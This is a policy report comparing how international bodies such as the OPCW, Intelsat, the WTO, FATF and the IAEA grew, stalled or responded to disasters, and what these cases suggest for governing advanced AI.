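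The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and requires owners to destroy their stocks. A preparatory commission began work in The Hague the following month. Over the next four years it hired provisional staff, wrote procedures and trained inspectors, although it had no authority to inspect anyone. Because of this preparation, the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could start inspecting within months of the Convention taking effect on 29 April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification.

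Almost every feature of the arrangement changed at once. Members have exact duties, and the body has its own inspectors, who can check declared stocks and private industry. Members also restrict trade in listed chemicals with states outside the Convention, which is a modest form of enforcement. The body's strongest formal power is to carry out short-notice inspections at a member's request, but no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years.

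The OPCW's mandate grew again in 2018. Russia had vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, so a majority of the OPCW's members voted to let its staff identify those responsible. Previously, the staff could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. The vote did not require a new treaty, and Russia could not veto it.

### Satellites

Intelsat, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, grew for a different reason. Its founders committed in their first agreement to replace that agreement.

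*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, studies this history as a model for jointly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. It explains why both sides accepted temporary terms. The United States wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a system that served only rich countries. European governments had no comparable technology, but everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe accepted weak terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later.

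Governments signed the interim agreement on 20 August 1964, two years after the US Congress had passed the necessary law. The members owned the satellites jointly, a committee made the decisions, and an American private company, Comsat, managed the system. There was no international staff. Each member's vote equalled its quota, or share of the investment. The text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61 per cent for the United States, 8.4 for the United Kingdom and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. (Forethought has 60.1 for the United States.)

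The agreement limited all later members to a combined 17 per cent, so the American share, initially 61 per cent, could never fall below about 50.6 per cent. The committee therefore could not decide anything against American wishes. But important decisions needed votes totalling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, which required some European support. For the choice of satellites and several other decisions about the first system, this margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. At the start, Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, enough for the United States to meet the lower margin with their support, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for good.

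Article IX required the committee to report by 1 January 1969 on whether to keep the interim arrangements permanently or replace them with an organisation that had a general conference and an international staff. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members would aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970. The new terms, whatever their form, had to protect existing investments and give every party some part in setting policy.

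Missing the deadline carried no penalty. Under Article XV the interim agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it, so a delay did not interrupt service, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. Three rounds of conferences followed, and Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that became the basis of the final text. Governments agreed the text in May 1971. COMSAT News (1973), the company's magazine, reported that Jamaica became the 54th country to accept it in December 1972, which brought it into force on 12 February 1973. That was three years after the target and eight and a half years after the interim agreement.

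According to a note to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the agreement could enter into force only once two-thirds of the interim parties, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it. The United States held more than half of the quotas, so it could have kept the interim terms in force indefinitely by refusing to ratify.

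The United States lost much of its control over Intelsat under the new terms. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) barred any member of the governing board from casting more than 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. The American governor could still defeat a proposal alone under the first rule, but needed three others to defeat it under the second. Intelsat also gained legal personality, an assembly in which each state had one vote, and its own director general. Comsat's management contract ended after six years.

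Intelsat's legal basis and staff changed most, and its membership had grown to 83 signatories by the end of 1972. Verification and enforcement changed little because they had never been difficult. The interim committee already approved every ground station, and a member that did not pay could lose its rights. Intelsat supplied a service that people wanted and that it could withhold. Cooperation of this kind is much easier than mutual restraint between rivals. Members also exempted the most sensitive satellite systems, those built solely for national security, from Intelsat's rules on separate systems.

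Intelsat's mature form lasted until 2001, when it was privatised. Forethought attributes this mainly to competition and to the end of the Cold War, after which the United States had less reason to use satellites to win over developing countries.

### Trade

The trade regime also began with a temporary agreement, but the organisation meant to take it over was never created. In October 1947, 23 governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of tariff cuts with rules to protect them. They applied it provisionally from January 1948 and expected an International Trade Organization to take it over and also deal with employment, investment and cartels. More than fifty countries signed that organisation's charter in Havana in March 1948. The US Congress never approved the charter, and the Truman administration stopped seeking approval at the end of 1950.

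GATT therefore continued without a proper organisation. Its staff formally belonged to the interim commission for the body that had failed. Members could keep many older laws that conflicted with the rules. A government that lost a dispute could also block the ruling, because adopting it required consensus. Even so, tariffs fell through successive rounds of negotiation, and membership reached 128 by the end of 1994. Verification was less of a problem than in arms control, since exporters notice when a foreign government shuts them out, and they complain to their own government.

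Members added to the agreement piece by piece, much as the theory of layering describes. They created a standing council in 1960 and a set of optional codes in 1979. By the 1980s the rules still did not cover services or intellectual property, which mattered more and more to rich countries. Blocked rulings also frustrated the United States, which threatened trade sanctions on its own authority.

When the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations opened in 1986, its mandate did not include a new organisation. Canada proposed one in 1990, when governments could see they would need a common structure for the agreements they were drafting. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced the provisional structure of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) on 1 January 1995, 47 years after GATT first applied.

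Legal basis, mandate and enforcement changed most. A ruling now takes effect unless every member rejects it, and the winning country can obtain permission to raise tariffs against a country that does not comply. Governments had to accept nearly all the new agreements as a package. Reluctant governments had a strong reason to join, because the United States and the European Community withdrew from the old GATT, and a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

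WTO enforcement still depended on the largest members. By December 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments to the Appellate Body that the body could no longer hear new appeals. A government that lost a case could then avoid a final ruling by appealing.

### What the intervals can and cannot show

| Enlargement | Start and end | Interval | Dimensions that changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
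| Eisenhower's proposal to the IAEA's statute in force | December 1953 – July 1957 | 3.6 years | Legal basis, staff, mandate |
| IAEA's statute to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | July 1957 – March 1970 | 12.6 years | Legal basis, verification |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme to the Additional Protocol | Mid-1991 – May 1997 | About 6 years | Verification |
| Geneva Protocol to the OPCW | June 1925 – April 1997 | 71.9 years | All except membership |
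| Of which: signature of the Chemical Weapons Convention to its entry into force | January 1993 – April 1997 | 4.3 years | Staff, then verification |
| Intelsat's interim agreement to its definitive agreement | August 1964 – February 1973 | 8.5 years | Legal basis, staff, membership |
| GATT's provisional application to the WTO | January 1948 – January 1995 | 47 years | Legal basis, mandate, enforcement |

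Apart from expansions that did not need a new treaty, such as the one the OPCW voted for in 2018, each of these steps took more than three and a half years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI. The exceptions suggest that an existing body with a broad mandate and majority voting can respond faster than states negotiating from scratch.

These changes had different triggers. A hidden weapons programme led to the Additional Protocol, a promised review led to the new Intelsat, and the WTO grew out of a commercial agenda that had become too large for its old framework. The discoveries and attacks also had their effect through existing work. Inspectors were available to use the new powers after 1991, and diplomats had a draft chemical weapons treaty before the Halabja attack. It is hard to tell what the same events would have produced without that earlier work.

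These four cases do not show how likely an AI arrangement is to grow, because they were chosen for having grown. Even if all four had shared some feature, bodies that stayed small might have shared it too. Estimating the odds would require looking at both kinds of case.

The cases are not independent of one another either. The WTO, the OPCW and the Additional Protocol all date from 1995 to 1997, soon after the end of the Cold War made many kinds of agreement easier. All three may have grown partly because the decade was unusually cooperative. Relations between the United States and China would have to improve a great deal to offer similar conditions.

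The intervals also depend on which arrangement is counted as the first. The chemical regime took 98 years counting from the Hague declaration of 1899, but only four counting from the preparatory commission. An average of the intervals would therefore mean very little, and the table is better evidence of how long particular obstacles lasted than of how long an AI body would take.

### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

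Researchers have compared AI with the nuclear case more than with the others. The works Hatz reviewed justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale, have military and civilian uses, and are strategically important. Many of them discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its limits. AI software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology at the start. The IAEA has also struggled to enforce its rules.

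Some of the reviewed works add that governments do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. This contrast is weaker than it appears, because governments that agreed nuclear weapons were dangerous still disagreed about who should control them. The Baruch Plan failed while the memory of Hiroshima was freshest, and the IAEA was not founded until twelve years after the bombing.

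The most promising alternative to monitoring software is monitoring hardware. Baker, another researcher in the review, argued that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if it focused on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain. Each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

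But chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find hidden ones harder to detect. A trained model can also be copied once its weights are public, and Sastry and colleagues found no direct nuclear parallel for that risk. Belfield's case assumes that the most capable systems will keep needing enormous amounts of compute in a few places. Belfield acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case. The nuclear analogy is therefore strongest for the newest and most expensive systems, and it weakens as their abilities become cheaper to reproduce.

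Hatz defended comparing AI with nuclear technology because the comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of designs that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. This defence is reasonable, but Hatz included only works that draw recommendations from nuclear history, and people who think the comparison is useless are less likely to write them. Several of the researchers were also cautious. Ord noted that history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe noted that the early attempt to control nuclear weapons is a sample of one.

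## Arrangements that stayed small, stalled or did without a treaty

Many international arrangements never acquire a treaty, inspectors or a large staff. Some still change what governments do, while others have occupied diplomats for decades with little result. A light arrangement may therefore be enough for some of the problems AI raises, if it resembles the ones that worked.

### The Financial Action Task Force

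The most successful example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, the disguising of criminal profits as legitimate income. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989. The summit declaration (American Presidency Project) lists the task force last among eight measures in a paragraph about drugs. The leaders asked it to review existing efforts, consider further ones and finish a report by April 1990. The report came out on 19 April, according to Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament.

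The task force stayed open after completing its assignment. Its 16 founding members (15 countries and the European Commission) and later members kept renewing its mandate for fixed terms, until ministers made it open-ended in April 2019. FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), records that the staff had grown from three to 50. FATF now has 40 members, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, according to Trager (2026), who wants to copy the model for AI.

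FATF still has no treaty. A legal commentary, Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015), classes it among "soft organizations". Its mandate is explicitly non-binding, its rules are recommendations, and its members decide by consensus. FATF has grown in membership, mandate, verification and enforcement, but its legal basis has hardly changed. It manages with a small staff because governments lend it experts, and because regional bodies, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank carry out many of the country assessments.

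The Financial Action Task Force increases its pressure on governments in stages, starting with standards that its members agree on. They adopted the first 40 Recommendations in 1990, and the current version requires countries to make money laundering a crime and to have banks identify the real owners of accounts and report suspicious transactions.

Experts from other governments then review each country and publish their findings. France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first reviews in 1991. The reviewers check whether a country has the right laws and, since 2013, how well its measures work, judged against 11 goals. A country can face closer scrutiny if, for example, it falls well short on 20 of the 40 recommendations or scores low on six of the 11 goals.

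If the problems are serious and the government promises to fix them by agreed dates, FATF puts the country on its "grey list". Countries with more serious failings go on the "black list". FATF asks all governments to have their banks examine dealings with these countries more closely or, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting transactions. On 30 October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and FATF called for countermeasures against the first two, according to the National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

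Banks then apply much of the pressure, although grey-listing does not by itself require them to make extra checks on every customer connected with the country. A bank that mishandles a risky customer may face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Trager explains that many banks therefore find it simpler to stop doing business in listed countries. This gives companies there a reason to demand reform, and fear of the lists led industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines to do so.

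By February 2019, FATF had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. Russia and Israel, both on the first list in 2000, later became members. The lists were FATF's strongest tool, but it had none for its first eleven years, when its members preferred to rely on peer pressure. It needed no new legal basis to introduce them.

### Whether the lists really hurt

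The evidence that banks punish countries listed by FATF is less clear than FATF's reputation suggests. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that banks and investors may restrict access to capital in countries that do not comply. Morse found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border bank liabilities, but gaps in the data left only ten of the 47 listed countries in the calculation. When all 47 are included, along with 88 countries that FATF never listed, the association is much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information about individual customers, so a warning about a whole country may add little.

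More recent work did find an effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared money flows before and after grey-listing and looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. They estimated that grey-listing reduced banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. The damage was concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and capital.

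Governments may reform because they fear being listed, even if listing does little harm on average. This would explain why so many changed their laws while economists still disagree about the cost of being listed. It would also make the method fragile, since a government that risked listing and suffered little harm could encourage others to do the same.

Changing laws is also easier than reducing crime. Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results concern financial pressure and do not show whether money laundering declined. FATF's own reviews show poor results on one central aim, stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts. Of the 75 countries assessed by April 2019, none had achieved a high level of effectiveness, and 44 per cent were at the lowest level.

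### New rules within weeks

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF acted much faster than a treaty negotiation could have. It held an emergency meeting in Washington on 29 and 30 October and published eight rules against the financing of terrorism the next day, 50 days after the attacks. Under the rules, members were to freeze terrorists' assets and ensure that bank transfers carried the sender's name, among other things. Members were to assess themselves by the end of December and comply by June 2002, according to the US State Department page *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (International Information Programs, 2001). The OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002) announced that the first phase of the self-assessment was complete by 1 February 2002.

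FATF could move this quickly because it already had members, a secretariat and a method of review. The G7's finance ministers had also welcomed the emergency meeting in advance, in a statement archived by the G7 Information Centre. Much of the content already existed too. Under the first of the eight rules, countries were to ratify a 1999 UN treaty on terrorist financing and carry out binding Security Council resolutions. FATF has no treaty of its own, but it relies on the legal force of these UN agreements and resolutions. The Security Council later drew on FATF's standards as well. In March 2019 it adopted an existing FATF standard as a requirement for all states, which must make terrorist financing a crime even when nobody can link the money to a particular attack.

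### Fairness and side effects

FATF's 40 members write the standards, but most countries that must meet them are not members and take part only through regional bodies. In February 2025, more than half of the countries on the grey list were in sub-Saharan Africa. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) accepted that poor countries were over-represented, but noted that FATF had recently added Bulgaria, Croatia and Monaco to the list. In *Do Things Fall Apart?*, Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) challenged the common assumption that the listing process is infallible and observed that few researchers had examined its politics and biases.

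Poor countries may also lack the people and money to comply. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries were rated low, as reported in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. FATF agreed to give these countries more support and tailor its assessments to them, without changing its standards.

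Banks cause further harm when they drop whole groups of customers instead of judging each one, a practice known as de-risking. Charities, migrants sending money home and small exporters can lose their accounts even though they have done nothing wrong. FATF discourages this and warns that it pushes people towards unregulated services, where crime is harder to detect. But FATF has limited control over the banks, and its power comes from their caution.

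FATF is much weaker against a large country. Its members suspended Russia in February 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but have not blacklisted it despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Listing requires consensus, and several members have close economic ties with Russia.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

A second informal club controls exports instead of payments. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven countries that sold nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The rules they published in 1978 list nuclear materials and equipment that members should export only if the buyer accepts international safeguards and promises not to make nuclear explosives.

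The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 members, no treaty and no permanent secretariat. Japan's diplomatic mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. Each government applies the rules through its own export laws. When one member refuses a sale, it tells the others so that they do not make the sale instead. Without this rule, a country that refused a sale would lose business and do little to stop the buyer.

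The group held no full meeting for more than a decade after 1978. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 revived it. In 1992 members extended their controls to goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, which Iraq had bought in large quantities. They also agreed to supply major nuclear items only to countries with all their nuclear material under safeguards. An informal arrangement can evidently go years without meeting and still be useful when governments need it.

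The group delayed some weapons programmes and made them more expensive, but determined buyers evaded its controls. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, using workshops and middlemen in countries outside the group. Members also relax the rules for friendly countries. In 2008 the United States persuaded the others to exempt India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's founding. China has built reactors in Pakistan that other members consider contrary to the rules, and says it had promised them before it joined.

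### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has nearly the opposite combination of strengths. It opened for signature in September 1996, and a preparatory commission in Vienna began building the organisation that would check compliance. Thirty years later, the treaty has not entered into force, and the commission still has preparatory status.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, ratify it. Some nuclear powers insisted on this rule because they did not want to give up testing while a rival remained free to test, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification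 in 2023. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed only 65 ratifications, from any countries, so its preparatory commission finished its work in four years.

The commission has nevertheless built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories. They detect vibrations in the ground and the oceans, very low-pitched sounds in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The treaty does not yet bind the commission's members, but they pay for the network, partly because its data also helps with tsunami warnings and earthquake research.

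The commission can detect nuclear tests, but it does not yet have all the verification powers that the treaty provides. Its network can miss very small explosions, and nobody can demand an inspection of a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. The commission also cannot penalise anyone, and North Korea kept testing after the first detection. Still, reliable detection makes it harder for a government to test in secret, which may discourage testing without any formal penalty.

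### Biological weapons and the talks of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons in 1975, but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme while it was a member. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty offered other members no practical way to check.

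From 1995 members negotiated an addition to the treaty that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits. The draft was more than 200 pages long when the United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch cheating, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons and can destroy the evidence quickly. They also feared that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. Other governments had objections too, and some wanted the treaty to loosen export controls, which Western countries refused.

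That autumn somebody posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The talks collapsed despite this potential focusing event. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without agreement. In 2006 members created a support unit with three staff. They have discussed verification again since 2022, but the treaty still has no inspectors.

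Within three months of the September 2001 attacks, the United States backed new FATF rules on terrorist financing but blocked new international checks for biological weapons. The FATF rules used methods that regulators already applied to American banks. The weapons checks would have opened American laboratories to foreigners, and officials doubted that this would help expose anyone else's weapons.

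### Cyber security and autonomous weapons

Russia raised cyber security at the UN General Assembly in 1998. The UN then convened a series of small expert groups, the first of which failed to agree on a report in 2005. A later group concluded in 2013 that international law applies to what states do online, and in 2015 another proposed 11 voluntary norms, such as not damaging a country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The next group failed to reach agreement in 2017. Talks open to every UN member followed, and in July 2025 states agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

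Governments took 27 years to create a regular meeting that decides by consensus and has no power to investigate a cyberattack or determine who carried it out. The talks also produced agreed language, which governments now cite when they accuse one another, and a directory of officials to call in an emergency. These help with misunderstandings but do little to restrain a government that believes it gains from hacking and can deny responsibility.

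Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, followed a similar course. Members of a UN treaty on conventional weapons decided in 2013 to take up the subject and adopted 11 non-binding principles in 2019. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States proposed a path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

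Consensus slowed both sets of talks, since any government could hold up the rest. By contrast, a former OECD official noted in IPS Journal that members of the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention approve assessments of countries by consensus minus one, so a single objector cannot block one. But changing the voting rule would not solve the problem of detection, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second.

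### Why some of them worked

Much of the difference between these arrangements comes from whether members could exclude violators from something valuable, whether others could detect cheating, and whether the major powers wanted the result.

| Arrangement | Could members withhold something valuable? | Could others detect cheating? | Did the major powers want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | Yes, access to banks | Missing laws easily, laundering poorly | Yes | Most countries changed their laws |
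| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, nuclear technology | Partly, through safeguards and intelligence | Mostly, with exceptions for friends | Common export rules with gaps |
| Test-ban commission | No | Yes, except for very small explosions | Divided | Working network, treaty not in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little | Poorly | They wanted the ban, but the United States rejected the checks | Ban without inspectors |
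| UN cyber talks | No | Sometimes, and slowly | They wanted talks more than limits | Voluntary norms and a permanent forum |
| Autonomous weapons talks | No | Poorly | The United States and Russia resisted binding rules | Drafting begins after 13 years |

The test ban stalled despite good detection, while FATF's standards spread even though actual laundering was poorly detected. The two clubs that could exclude outsiders from something valuable also had the most support from major powers. With only six cases, we cannot tell which advantage mattered more.

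The conditions also affect one another. The United States supported FATF partly because American banks and regulators were well placed to enforce its rules, and opposed biological inspections partly because it doubted they would detect anything. The former OECD official in IPS Journal argues that governments can create new bodies quickly when they want to, citing FATF. That is true, but what governments want depends partly on whether they expect the body to work.

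FATF also had an easier task than an agreement on mutual restraint would have. Its reviewers start with laws, which governments publish, and a country that is slow to improve does not gain a decisive advantage over the others. In the repeated game between two states racing to develop AI, each must learn quickly what the other is actually doing. A FATF for AI could establish whether a country requires its companies to test their models, but it would have more trouble finding out whether a company had secretly trained a forbidden model.

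Exclusion works best against countries that need what the club controls. Most countries depend on foreign suppliers for advanced chips and models, so a club of suppliers could put considerable pressure on them. It would have much less influence over the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or over China, which is building its own supply chain. The exceptions for India and the failure to blacklist Russia suggest that such a club would be most lenient with the countries whose AI systems matter most.

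## Which disasters produced new bodies

The September 2001 attacks led to new FATF rules within 50 days, but the anthrax letters that autumn did not save the talks on biological weapons. Political scientists have studied, mostly within single countries, why some shocks change policy and others do not. Their theories help explain the international cases too, although creating an international body requires many governments to act at once.

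### Focusing events and policy windows

John Kingdon, who studied how the US government took up health and transport issues, published the best-known account in 1984. He argued that problems, solutions and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Occasionally a pressing problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide, and a "policy window" opens. It soon closes as attention moves elsewhere, so advocates who start drafting only after a disaster will often be too late.

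A sudden disaster, or focusing event, can open a window for policy change. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* (Birkland and Schwaeble, 2019) notes that the effects of such events differ between periods and fields. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups then worked to widen or contain the issue.

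Governments can respond quickly to a disaster without understanding its causes or removing them. In a later paper, Birkland criticised his own early work for its "rather mechanistic" assumption that focusing events lead people to learn about the underlying problems.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out that Kingdon's framework also does not easily explain why policy often stays the same when an issue is already on the agenda. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed this to "policy monopolies", in which a settled group controls both how people define an issue and who may take part in decisions about it. Policy can change abruptly when the monopoly breaks down.

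### The oil embargo and the International Energy Agency

In October 1973 Arab oil producers began cutting their output from about 20.8 million barrels a day to 15.8 million. They also stopped deliveries to the United States, the Netherlands and several other countries to make them change their policies towards Israel. By 1 January 1974 the benchmark price of a barrel had risen from $2.59 to $11.65.

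The industrial countries already had an emergency oil-sharing plan, adopted through the OECD. But it covered only the European members and needed a unanimous decision to start, and nobody formally proposed using it. Richard Scott, former chief lawyer of the International Energy Agency (IEA), describes the plan's weaknesses in the IEA's 1994 official history. Officials knew about them before the embargo and had spent part of the summer of 1973 discussing how to bring in the United States and Canada.

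US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger proposed a new energy group in December 1973. Thirteen governments met in Washington in February 1974, and all except France agreed to continue the work in a smaller forum. That forum met in Brussels from March to November and drafted a treaty, which 16 countries signed on 18 November, 13 months after the embargo began. France did not join, but it abstained in the OECD vote on the new International Energy Agency (IEA) instead of blocking it. The IEA could therefore use the OECD's staff, buildings and legal status immediately.

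The IEA's founders designed it to avoid the failures of 1973. Most decisions need only a majority, and countries that consume more oil have more votes. If the group's oil supply falls by 7 per cent, the secretariat makes a finding that triggers oil sharing unless governments vote to stop it. The members applied the treaty provisionally from the day they signed it, more than a year before it formally took effect in January 1976. The agency has since extended its work to climate change and access to energy.

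An IPS Journal article by a former OECD official cites the International Energy Agency as evidence that governments in a crisis do not wait for the perfect institutional fit. The governments did act quickly, but their delegates in Brussels spent much of their time working out that fit, including voting rules, the secretariat's powers and the link to the OECD. The group was fairly small and most of its members feared another embargo, which helped them act quickly.

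### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though little radiation escaped. The United States, Sweden and the Netherlands later asked the IAEA to have governments prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. Governments saw the value of a treaty but expected it to take a long time, so they began with non-binding guidelines. The IAEA issued guidelines on assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). It also began sending teams to review safety at power plants and set up a system for reporting incidents.

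A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after that. Negotiators then completed two conventions in four months, and the IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how states will request and give help.

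The notification convention took effect on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that most countries with nuclear power plants had promised to observe it before then. It does not apply to nuclear weapons, but the five declared nuclear powers pledged to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties.

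The two accidents are useful to compare because they involved the same technology, the same agency and similar proposals. Before 1986 governments had treated reactor safety mainly as a national matter, since a power plant, unlike a ship or an aircraft, stays in one country. Fallout across Europe made that position hard to defend. But by then negotiators also had the guidelines to start from, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, called for an international safety regime. We cannot tell how quickly governments would have acted if Chernobyl had happened in 1979.

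The rapid response also left the hardest question for later, since neither convention specifies how safe a reactor must be. States adopted a convention on reactor safety in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relies on national reports that other members review, not on international inspectors. After Chernobyl, states gave the IAEA new duties instead of creating a new intergovernmental organisation, and the agency now runs an emergency centre around the clock.

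Nuclear plant operators went further than governments in some respects. Within a year of Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and in 1989 operators from many countries formed a world association. An accident can therefore change how an industry supervises itself even when governments agree on little.

### The financial crash of 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008. On 2 April 2009, the leaders of the G20 created the Financial Stability Board at their London summit. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for weaknesses in the financial system and coordinate rules.

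The Financial Stability Board replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The forum's few members came mostly from rich economies and used it mainly to exchange information. It failed to prevent the 2008 crash, but in April of that year it had published 67 recommendations for making markets and banks more resilient. The board inherited the forum's members, staff and programme of work.

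The G20 countries that had been outside the forum, including China, India and Brazil, joined the new body. Its mandate was also broader, and members promised to apply agreed standards and undergo peer review, but its charter created no legal obligations. The lack of legal obligations helps to explain the speed of the change, since leaders could make it at a summit without asking any parliament to ratify a treaty. Governments also enlarged an existing institution before considering an entirely new one, as Jupille and colleagues would predict.

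### Bhopal and COVID-19

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The immediate death toll was far higher than Chernobyl's, but no comparable international agreement followed. The gas did not reach another country, and much of the dispute was over what the plant's American parent company owed the victims. The United States passed a law on emergency planning in 1986, and chemical companies started voluntary safety programmes. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents in June 1993, eight and a half years after the leak. Few countries have ratified it, and it has no inspectors.

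COVID-19 crossed borders and killed about seven million people, according to UN Geneva (2025). The World Health Organization, which already had nearly universal membership, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but its members did not decide to negotiate a new agreement until December 2021. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the declaration. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a statement from PAHO, the organisation's office for the Americas.

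The agreement is still not open for signature. Members postponed its most disputed part, an annex under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the World Health Organization during a pandemic emergency. Countries that supply samples want to be sure they will receive the products, while countries with large drug industries have to consider what their companies will accept.

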